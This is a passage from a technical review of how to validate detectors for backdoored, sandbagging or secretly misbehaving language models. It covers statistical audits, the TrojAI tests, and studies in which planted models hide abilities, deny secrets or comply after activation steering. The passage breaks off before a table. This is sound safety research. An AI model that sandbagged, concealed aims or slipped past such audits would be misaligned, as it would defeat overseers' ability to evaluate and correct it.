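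False-discovery control is also the natural choice for scanning thousands of models, but it is hard to apply with rank p-values. In the example with 10,000 models, the ten compromised ones would each need a p-value of at most $10 \times 0.05/10{,}000 = 0.00005$, even if they ranked above all the others. Getting a p-value that small takes about 20,000 clean models for comparison.

These corrections don't help if the p-values are wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models report less confidence when they make a mistake in a maths problem. For one Qwen model the p-value was 0.0118, and Holm's correction over three main comparisons raised it to 0.0235, still below 0.05. But the calculation treated 379 pairs of reasoning steps as independent, although many came from the same problems. When Theron averaged the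 results within each problem, the p-value was 0.0591 before any correction. The same error can occur in a battery that asks several questions about one passage.

A tester who only needs to know whether anything is wrong can compare models by their highest score on any test in the battery. The tester puts all the tests on a common scale, finds each clean model's highest score, and ranks the suspect's highest score among these. Because this is a single comparison, 19 clean models are enough for the 5% level however many tests the battery contains. It also automatically accounts for overlap between tests, because the clean models' scores overlap in the same way.

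Khilar uses this method to combine scores from different layers, and the results depend heavily on how the scores are scaled. Some layers produced much higher scores in clean models than others did, so Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest clean value at that layer. With this change, the method recovered the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The layers with the highest clean scores were also the ones where the trigger showed up most clearly.

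### Testing the same service every day

Repeating a test produces more false alarms, just as adding tests does. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an average of 3.65 false alarms a year, and the chance of a year without one is under 3%. A battery of six such tests would average 22. For a single daily test to average only one false alarm a year, its false-alarm rate has to be about 0.27%.

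An inflated false-alarm rate is harder to notice when a tester keeps adding data to one test and checks the result after each addition. A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% false-alarm rate if the tester checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further check gives random variation another chance to push the result past the threshold, and a tester who stops the first time this happens will keep only the alarming result.

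Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers, by comparing its scores with human labels. A standard significance test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change. After careful calibration, the classical Page–Hinkley drift detector kept its false alarms within the limit but detected one real change only 8% of the time.

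### Testing by betting

The betting audit by Richter and colleagues needs a baseline model, the current model and a function that scores an answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The imaginary gambler starts with wealth $W_0 = 1$, and the audit repeats four steps:

1. It sends a new prompt to both models and scores the answers, giving $b_t$ for the baseline and $b'_t$ for the current model.
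2. It settles the bet that the gambler made before seeing these scores, using the factor

$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

3. It updates the wealth, $W_t = W_{t-1} S_t$, and raises an alarm if the result is at least $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level.
4. Otherwise it retrains $\phi$ on all the scores so far and continues.

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that represents the gambler's guess about how the models differ. It learns to give high values to scores typical of the baseline and low values to scores typical of the current model. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the gambler can't lose everything on one bet. The tester sets the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0 to detect any change.

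Suppose $\epsilon = 0$ and $\phi$ gives 0.1 for the baseline's score and −0.1 for the current model's. The wealth then rises by a factor of 1.2. If the network's guesses typically raise wealth by 5% per prompt, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 62 prompts, since $1.05^{62} \approx 20.6$.

If the models behave alike, the two scores have the same distribution, so $\phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)$ averages zero and the expected factor is exactly 1. The network can't change this, because the gambler has to place each bet before seeing the scores that decide it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains the general rule. A non-negative factor whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed is an e-value, and multiplying successive e-values preserves this property. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold:

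$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha$$

If a gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, stopping at 20 would leave them with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

The audit's detection rate of almost 80% on the least altered Llama models comes from 48 runs per model. The best evidence on false alarms comes from an additional experiment in which Richter and colleagues compared each of ten altered models with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. One model set off the alarm in 8% of its runs and the other nine never did, for a total of about 2 false alarms in 240 runs.

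They also compared the audit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from different distributions, and repeated the test after every batch of 25. The repeated test raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) on each of two models out of three, while the audit raised at most one in 24 (4.2%) on any model. These highest rates differ by only one alarm, and Li's experiment is much stronger evidence against repeated testing.

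### How much change to tolerate

With $\epsilon = 0$, the audit will eventually detect any difference in the scores, including harmless ones. Setting a higher tolerance requires a measure of how large a change is. Richter and colleagues use the largest average gap that a network of the permitted kind can find between the two sets of scores:

$$D = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\big]$$

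If $D \le \epsilon$, the numerator of $S_t$ averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$. So the gambler can't expect to profit from a tolerated change, and the 5% guarantee still holds.

To choose $\epsilon$, they measure the distance produced by a change that the tester would accept. In one experiment, they ran the same Llama model with a different temperature and other sampling settings, which gave a distance of 0.0038. With $\epsilon$ set to this value, the audit flagged all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks such as grammar or translation, in every run. These alarms were justified because the fine-tuning had made all five versions more toxic. One was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

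Another experiment set the tolerance at the change caused by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. The examples made little difference with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the audit detected a swap to a better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was much larger. The substitute scored 0.123, and the audit raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. This was the correct result under that tolerance, but a customer who never used worked examples might well have wanted to know about the swap.

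The guarantee applies to the true distance, but the tester only has an estimate of it. For the more heavily altered models, the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts, so the tolerance depends partly on how many prompts the tester uses to set it. In two cases where the change was supposedly within the tolerance, the audit raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three alarms. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so these results are compatible with the guarantee.

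The audit is not designed for backdoors. It can test several behaviours at once if the network receives all their scores together, but it then allows only one overall tolerance. If each behaviour needs its own tolerance, the researchers suggest running separate audits with a Bonferroni correction. With six audits, each gambler's wealth has to reach 120 instead of 20, which takes about 60% more prompts if wealth grows at a steady rate.

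A change in the scoring function can also cause false alarms. The audit avoids this by scoring both models' answers at the same time. A tester who no longer has access to the old model can use its saved answers, but should score them again alongside the new ones. For monitors that have no baseline model, Li adds a fixed set of human-labelled answers and has the AI judge score them again at regular intervals. These answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

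### Monitoring with no end date

A single betting test becomes slow to detect a fault if it runs for a long time before the fault appears. While the models behave alike, the gambler finds no real pattern and tends to lose money. If the gambler's wealth has fallen to 0.01 by then, it has to grow 2,000-fold to reach an alarm threshold of 20.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a method that avoids this by adding a new gambler with 1 unit at every observation. The monitor tracks their total wealth:

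$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The return $r_t$ is the value of the gamblers' chosen function on the new observation, minus that function's average over a calibration set of clean examples. Gamblers who join shortly before a fault have had little time to lose money, so the monitor can react quickly.

When nothing has changed, each gambler has at most 1 unit on average, so the total after $t$ observations averages at most $t$. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least $1/\alpha$ observations. With one observation a day and a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 days apart on average. This monitor will probably raise a false alarm eventually, whereas the behavioural audit has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. For a service that runs for years, faster detection seems worth the occasional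 false alarm.

The guarantee strictly holds only as the calibration set becomes infinitely large. But Zhou and colleagues report good control of false alarms with as few as 30 clean examples, provided that the examples are independent of the monitored data and withheld from the gamblers. On three real text and image datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned what to look for detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level.

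Real data can break these assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied detectors of this type to real forecast streams that did not meet the conditions for the guarantee, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the monitor on clean data, exactly as it will be deployed and for as long as it will operate in practice, and publishing the number of alarms next to any theoretical guarantee. In that system, the harm came from the automatic response to each alarm, so anyone who connects a monitor to an automatic rollback should first work out how much harm a false alarm would do.

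## Validating a detector before relying on it

Most of the detection rates given so far come from researchers who tested their own detector on faulty models they had built themselves. A detector can do well in such a test for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, all the backdoors may come from one training recipe, or the designer may have adjusted the scoring after seeing which models the detector got wrong. Such tests are reasonable for developing an idea, but anyone who plans to rely on a detector needs a stricter one.

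### What a fair test requires

Someone other than the detector's author should build the faulty models used to test it. The author can know what kind of fault to expect, but should not be told the triggers, the planted behaviour or the training settings. Authors who build their own test models tend to make them too similar. For instance, all 41 models in the main test of Microsoft's trigger scanner had the same trigger.

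For every faulty model, the builder should fine-tune a clean counterpart from the same starting model, with the same settings and the same data minus the triggered examples. If the clean models are instead official releases, a detector can get a perfect score just by detecting that a model has had further training.

The author then freezes the whole procedure: the layer, the prompts, the formula, the threshold, and what to do if a scan crashes. Khilar did part of this by fixing the scoring formula before inventing the trigger phrases. Publishing a hash of the program the same day lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed.

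The builder keeps the test models secret ("sequestered"), runs the frozen program on them and reports the results. Some of the models should come from families that the detector's author never used in development. The builder should report each family separately, because an average can hide a failure on one family, such as that of Lelle's main weight statistic on Llama.

This procedure only tests the detector on faults introduced without the detector in mind, so the results do not establish how well it would perform against an opponent who knows about it.

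### How TrojAI tested its detectors

The TrojAI programme used a procedure close to this one on a large scale. Its test team, which included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and other research teams designed the detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that each round normally had three sets of models. The research teams received the training set. NIST kept the test set on its own machines and accepted a new submission from each team roughly every 12 hours. It also withheld a holdout set, because a team that submits often enough can learn about the test set from its scores alone.

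Each submission was a sealed software package, which NIST ran without an internet connection. NIST did not send the test models to the researchers because the programme wanted automatic detection, and people could have solved cases by inspecting the models themselves. The test team made later rounds harder by shrinking the training sets, from about 1,000 models in the image rounds of 2020 to 12 in a language-model round of April 2024.

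The tests were easier than real use in one respect. The test team generally rejected models that were inaccurate or whose triggers worked poorly, because detectors kept mistaking badly trained models for backdoored ones. But someone who downloads models from the internet can't exclude the badly trained ones in advance.

### Detectors that worked for one round

To measure over-specialisation, the test team took the detectors that research teams had submitted in image-classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran them on the models from all three rounds. It scored them by cross-entropy loss, which for one model is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always assigns a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a research team passed a round if its detector's loss was below 0.345. The table summarises Reese and colleagues' descriptions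 of some of the leading detectors.

| Team | Built for | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| ARM–UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 3 | Good (several submissions) | Good | Poor |
| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Purdue–Rutgers | Round 4 | Good (some submissions) | Fair | Good |

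It is fairer to judge a detector on later rounds than on earlier ones, because a buyer will use it on models that don't exist yet. None of the detectors built for rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4. Reese and colleagues count the Purdue–Rutgers team's progress as a success for the programme because the team's detectors worked on more rounds over time, but by round 4 the team could already use the training models from rounds 2 and 3.

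An over-fitted detector has memorised its training models instead of learning what backdoors have in common. Three early Purdue–Rutgers submissions to round 4 did very well on the training set and poorly on the test and holdout sets. The next submission did worse on the training set but better on the test and holdout sets, and beat the round. In the cases the test team examined, detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

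A single loss figure can't explain why a detector failed on a new round. It may have lost the ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones, or it may still rank them well but give all the new models higher scores. Signal-detection theory separates these two failures. If $H$ is the detector's sensitivity, $F$ its false-alarm rate and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

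$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$d'$ measures how well the detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, and the criterion $c$ measures its bias against raising an alarm. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones in a familiar model family, which gives $d' = 2.6$ and $c = 0$. In a new family, it flags 99% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones. Its $d'$ is still 2.1, but $c$ has fallen to −1.3, so a new threshold based on clean models from that family would solve most of the problem. If it flagged 60% of both backdoored and clean models, $d'$ would be 0 and no threshold would help.

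Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that language models with similar accuracy at deciding when to use a tool can differ in how often they use it. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on one benchmark, but Gemma rarely used the tool, while Phi used it on most questions.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Natural trojans, the shortcuts a model picks up in ordinary training, make it harder to define a false alarm. The TrojAI test team looked for clean models that at least half of the research teams' best detectors had misclassified as backdoored. It found 126 among the 1,730 clean test models in rounds 1 to 12, or about 7%. The share was 14% in rounds 1 and 5 but about 1% in round 11.

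These models had some features in common. In round 4, they had generally received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. But neither pattern appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were classified correctly. The test team did not establish whether the misclassified models had natural trojans.

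It did look for such weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, by optimising small patches to make a model misread a sign. In backdoored models, this search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. On kinds of sign with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the team excluded rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

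Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses probably did not distort the programme's scores. Their conclusion is convincing for round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean models had been misclassified by half of the detectors. The experiment can't explain why the same happened to 36 of the 252 clean models in round 5.

Natural weaknesses can be very specific. The test team fine-tuned a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock ($z = -14.3$). The team had picked that hour from 288 time windows, but a value this extreme would remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

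There are no comparable figures for language models. Nobody in the TrojAI programme counted how often a clean language model has a weakness that a detector would mistake for a backdoor. The programme's chapter on natural trojans in language models defines the term but only measures planted triggers. In one experiment, two backdoored Gemma 2 models each gave more attention to their own trigger word than a clean Gemma 2 did, on five prompts per trigger.

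Whoever builds a test set should decide in advance how to count clean models with a real weakness, such as the official Mistral release that Messenger's scan flagged. The simplest solution is to report the false-alarm rate both with and without such models.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

The test team kept many of the models it had rejected for unreliable triggers, and later used them to test whether detectors depend on a strong backdoor. In a question-answering round from August 2023, backdoored models had qualified only if they scored above 0.75 at producing the planted answer when triggered. Most of the rejects scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every submitted detector on them, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. These detectors were evidently responding to something that remains when the backdoor is weak.

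The language-model round of April 2024 gave a worse result. Its official backdoors worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts, and four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC on the official test set. The test team tried those detectors on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Scores would probably have fallen somewhat on any new models, because the team had picked these detectors for their perfect scores on an official test set of only 12 models. Even so, the result is reason enough not to assume that a detector that finds strong backdoors will also find weak ones.

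Weak backdoors also require more tries to find through behavioural searches. If a trigger works 20% of the time, a tester who tries the right phrase once will probably see nothing, and needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once. A test set should include backdoors with several success rates, and the results should include the detector's sensitivity at each rate.

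### Graded faults for a behavioural battery

A tester can validate a behavioural battery in a similar way, by damaging copies of a sound model by known amounts and recording the smallest fault the battery detects. The tester can store the weights at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits to simulate lower precision, and raise the temperature in steps to simulate a wrong setting. Since many serving faults affect only some requests, the tester should also send 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the test questions to a damaged copy and the rest to the sound one.

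Small faults take far more answers to detect than large ones. Suppose a prompt has two plausible next tokens, one of which scores 1 higher than the other. The reference runs at temperature 1, and the tester counts how often each service picks the higher-scoring token. The formula for comparing two accuracies gives the number of answers the tester needs from each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a wrong temperature at the 5% significance level.

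| Temperature in use | Share of answers with the leading token | Answers needed from each service |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 73.1% | – |
| 1.1 | 71.3% | about 9,500 |
| 1.2 | 69.7% | about 2,800 |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | about 670 |
| 2.0 | 62.2% | about 290 |

With 1,000 answers from each service, this test would usually detect a temperature of 1.5 but would miss 1.2 more than half the time. A real battery has many prompts, some of them more sensitive than this one, so the tester has to measure the battery's detection limit by experiment.

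The tester should run the battery repeatedly at each level. If it raises an alarm in all 20 runs at one level, its true detection rate at that level is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The tester should also record how much accuracy the model loses at each level, because 4-bit weights might hardly affect one model and badly damage another. A pass then means, for example, that the service is probably not using 4-bit weights or a temperature above 1.5. It does not rule out faults that the tester did not inject, such as the bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning after an idle hour.

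### Sham controls

Some runs should be shams, in which the tester goes through all the steps of introducing a fault but leaves the model unchanged. For a serving fault, this means redeploying the same model with the same settings. Whoever interprets the results shouldn't know which runs are shams. An alarm is evidence of a fault only to the extent that alarms are more common after real faults than after shams.

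In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report interference with their own computation. The experiment altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, for instance by adding a direction to the residual stream, and asked each model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, it asked the same question without altering anything. A model that always answers yes would detect every real change, but it would also answer yes in every sham run, so its answers would not distinguish the two.

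Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the models' reports had an AUC of 0.5007. For plain yes-or-no answers, the AUC is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(H - F)$, where $H$ and $F$ are the rates of yes answers in real and sham runs. The models would therefore have said yes only about 0.14 percentage points more often in real runs than in sham runs.

A result this close to chance might only mean that the experiment couldn't detect anything. Ferrara checked this with a positive control, a model fine-tuned to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams, on directions absent from its training. Linear probes on the activations also distinguished real runs from sham runs, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Those models' activations therefore contained the information, but their answers did not reveal it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time,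 although its stated confidence differed somewhat between real and sham runs (AUC 0.647).

Ferrara also planned a stricter control, a random change that disrupts the model's output as much as the real one does. This control would show whether a model detects the specific change or only notices that something is disrupting it. Ferrara matched the disruption properly in only one of the eight models, but this doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the models had already failed the easier comparison with shams. The result might not hold for larger models. In earlier experiments that Ferrara's design builds on, Lindsey found that a large model sometimes noticed an injected concept, and that production models raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

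### A fault or something that accompanies it

A detector can beat its shams and still be tracking the wrong thing. In most backdoor experiments, the trigger words and the planted behaviour occur together, so a detector that merely recognises the words looks just as good as one that recognises the behaviour. To separate them, the tester needs cases in which only one of the two is present:

| Case | Alarm if the detector tracks the behaviour | Alarm if it tracks the words |
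|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No |
| Trigger present, backdoor works | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger present, backdoor fails | No | Yes |
| Same words given to a clean twin | No | Yes |

The last two rows are decisive, but published tests often leave them out. Dong and colleagues applied the same principle to their tool questions. They asked about using a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, so a model that relied only on a humidifier's function would get one of the two wrong.

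TrojAI's test team trained linear probes on language models to detect when a backdoor was active, and checked whether the probes were only detecting a word from the trigger. When the ordinary prompts contained none of the trigger's words, a probe did well even on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model had computed anything. When the team added the trigger's last word to the ordinary prompts, the same probe did no better than chance. Probes from about the fourth layer onwards did well with both sets of prompts, so they were detecting more than that word.

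The probes may still have been detecting the complete trigger instead of the behaviour. Some of the backdoors had been trained to produce the planted text immediately after the trigger, and for these the best probe had an average AUC of 0.998. For a second group, which could produce the text at any later point, the average was 0.865. Reese and colleagues labelled a prompt as active only if the planted text appeared within 50 tokens. If that happened on 60% of triggered prompts, a probe that responded only to the trigger would have an AUC of 0.857, close to the measured figure. However, such a probe should do better when the trigger works more often, and in this second group the probes did slightly worse. Separate scores for triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed would help to settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

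In another TrojAI experiment, a control word prevented a false discovery. The test team used sparse autoencoders to compare a backdoored question-answering model with a clean one, and measured how much the active features changed when a prompt contained the trigger word "playfully". In several layers, the features changed more in the backdoored model, which looked like a sign of the backdoor. But the harmless word "talkative" produced the same pattern, so the difference was not specific to the trigger.

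The same reasoning applies to a detector that examines weights. Khilar's reset experiment showed that the scan had detected a trace the backdoor didn't depend on. Such a trace can still be a useful warning if it also appears with backdoors made in other ways. To find out, the tester needs models backdoored by several training methods, and matching clean models trained on the same phrases with harmless answers.

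## Comparing internal and behavioural checks on the same models

Detection rates from separate papers can't show whether internal or behavioural checks work better, because the papers test different models with different faults. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of check to the same models, with equal access, time and prior knowledge. The published comparisons meet only some of these conditions, and most concern behaviour that researchers planted.

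### Models that hide their ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, meaning that on at least one test they scored at least ten percentage points lower without a password in the prompt than with it. The other three were not, though two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging.

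In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. These were its estimates:

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
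| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Treated as scores, its estimates have an AUC of 0.33 after the first phase and 0.58 after the second, though each figure is based on only six pairs. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, since winning required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagging model. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning tasks where Oak was not sandbagging.

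Most of the first-phase errors came from behavioural evidence. The team ran each model with many different instructions and looked for surprising jumps in its scores, but Cedar's scores rose less than those of Yew, an innocent model. Some instructions unrelated to the task also raised innocent models' scores. Reading transcripts was no better, as the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's, while an automated reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science exam as suspiciously close to half.

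The most striking false alarm was Yew, a copy of the team's trusted reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected the suspect models to be more capable than the reference, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate.

The probes did better. They scored clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But the team couldn't establish what the probes were detecting and gave them little weight. The team had some reason to be cautious, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and raised suspicion of Maple. Maple's false alarm disappeared after the game, when the researchers compared its scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary chats. On Oak, the probes scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. This didn't mislead the team, because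 it had tested the probe by telling each model to underperform, and on Oak the score hadn't risen.

The most effective check was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from a stronger model and see how much its score improved. The team expected one example to release a hidden ability but not to teach a new one. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in line with how much ability it had hidden on each test. The team ran out of time with Oak, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that its score on the hacking challenges would have risen by 35 points. The team never trained Yew.

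This check also gives false alarms. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science exam, and the trusted reference improved by 10 points on some reasoning tasks. The procedure keeps whichever stage of training gives the largest gain, which probably inflates the result even for models that aren't sandbagging. The check also can't measure how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points, far more than the 13 points its password unlocked. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging, which testers can do without knowing whether a model was sandbagging.

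Training is partly an internal check and partly a behavioural one, since it requires access to the weights but the model is judged by its answers. It also had an advantage in the game, because the team began the second phase with everything it had learned in the first. The probes were at a disadvantage because the team relied mainly on prompts and transcripts while probes were available. The rules also barred everyone from identifying the original models the suspects came from, which excluded every method that subtracts a reference model's weights or activations.

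The ranking also depended on the models. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, behavioural tests identified one of the two sandbagging models, raised moderate suspicion of the other and flagged none of the three that were not sandbagging. After the main game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights. This raised the best score by an average of 9.4% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 3.8% on tasks where they were not, but the results overlapped too much to set a useful threshold.

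### Whether a good tool helps an investigator

The blue team had useful probe results but did not act on them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with many more models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned a model and made ten guesses about what was planted. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It made 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

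Three of the behavioural tools change how the model produces text. In text completion, the model continues a plain passage outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. Each tool had a basic version and a version in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

| Tool added to chat | Kind | Success rate |
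|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| The same three without helper | Behavioural | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The other internal tools were sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activations as predictions of the next token), and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to admit their behaviour, success rates with these tools averaged between 3 and 4 points lower than with chat alone.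 On the hardest group, no internal or behavioural tool added more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. Agents never used basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, they had the evidence but didn't follow it up. For example, when they investigated a model that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

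A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The summaries of test conversations had mixed effects. With them, the agent found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

For an earlier audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This is good evidence that people can discover a hidden aim, but four teams and one model are too few to rank the tools. Later studies replaced human teams with agents because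 people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Every agent in *AuditBench* could write the same amount of text, but the tools differed in the prompts they could use. The behavioural tools with a helper could send up to 100 new prompts on any subject the agent suggested. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always returned results from the same 50 general prompts, which may not reveal a behaviour that depends on context. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped to find it, while user sampling with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Internal tools might do considerably better if the agent could choose their prompts, and a more capable agent might also make better use of them.

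One comparison is biased in the other direction. Sparse autoencoders did best on a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, but that model was among the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. The agent found the planted bias in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. Even on this model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the behavioural tools in 15.

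These success rates are not sensitivities in the usual sense, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was instructed to identify one. The agent could make ten guesses, so a successful run could include nine wrong ones. The results do not show how often the same agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports a similar ranking for models that act on a secret but deny knowing it. One kind of model knew the user's gender, another followed a coded instruction in the prompt, and the third had a secret word. A smaller model, given the type of secret, tried to guess it. When the questions asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling gave success rates above 90% for the first two kinds. Internal tools also improved on reading the replies alone, though by less. Almost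 no method worked on the models with a secret word.

Here too, the test conditions partly explain the ranking. The behavioural tools obtained a new answer, while most of the internal ones examined activations from an existing reply. If that reply was a refusal, the model might not have used its secret, so there was less to find. On ordinary prompts, where the model did use its secret, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the guesses in most cases. As a control, the same information was taken from the unaltered models, and it mostly gave no improvement.

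In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked much stronger on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to unusual patterns that the training data had left in the activations. When they added unrelated conversations to the data and retrained the models, most of the advantage disappeared. Researchers who plant a behaviour with a small, narrow dataset may therefore overstate how well internal checks would detect the same behaviour elsewhere.

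### The audit gap

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) ask how close a model is to harmful behaviour, even if it never shows any. They distinguish static audits, which only observe a model, from interventions, which change its activations or weights to measure the effect. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the safety that static audits certify and the vulnerability that interventions reveal.

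To show that such a gap can exist, they made altered versions of three small models. These "dissociated" models refuse harmful requests as the originals do, but comply after a small change to the activations in one middle layer. The researchers measured this weakness with the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). Let $y$ be the model's normal answer, $y'$ its answer after someone adds a vector $\delta$ to its activations, and $S$ a harmlessness score from a separate model. Then

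$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\log(1 + \|\delta\|) + 0.0001}$$

The LVS is the loss of harmlessness relative to the size of the push, $\delta$. If harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and $\delta$ has length 19, the LVS is about 1.5/3.0 = 0.5. A computer search finds the $\delta$ that does most to make the model begin a compliant answer. The reported figure is the median LVS over 24 harmful requests.

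The table lists results for each original model and then for its altered version. The first two rows are static audits, and the others are interventions or their controls.

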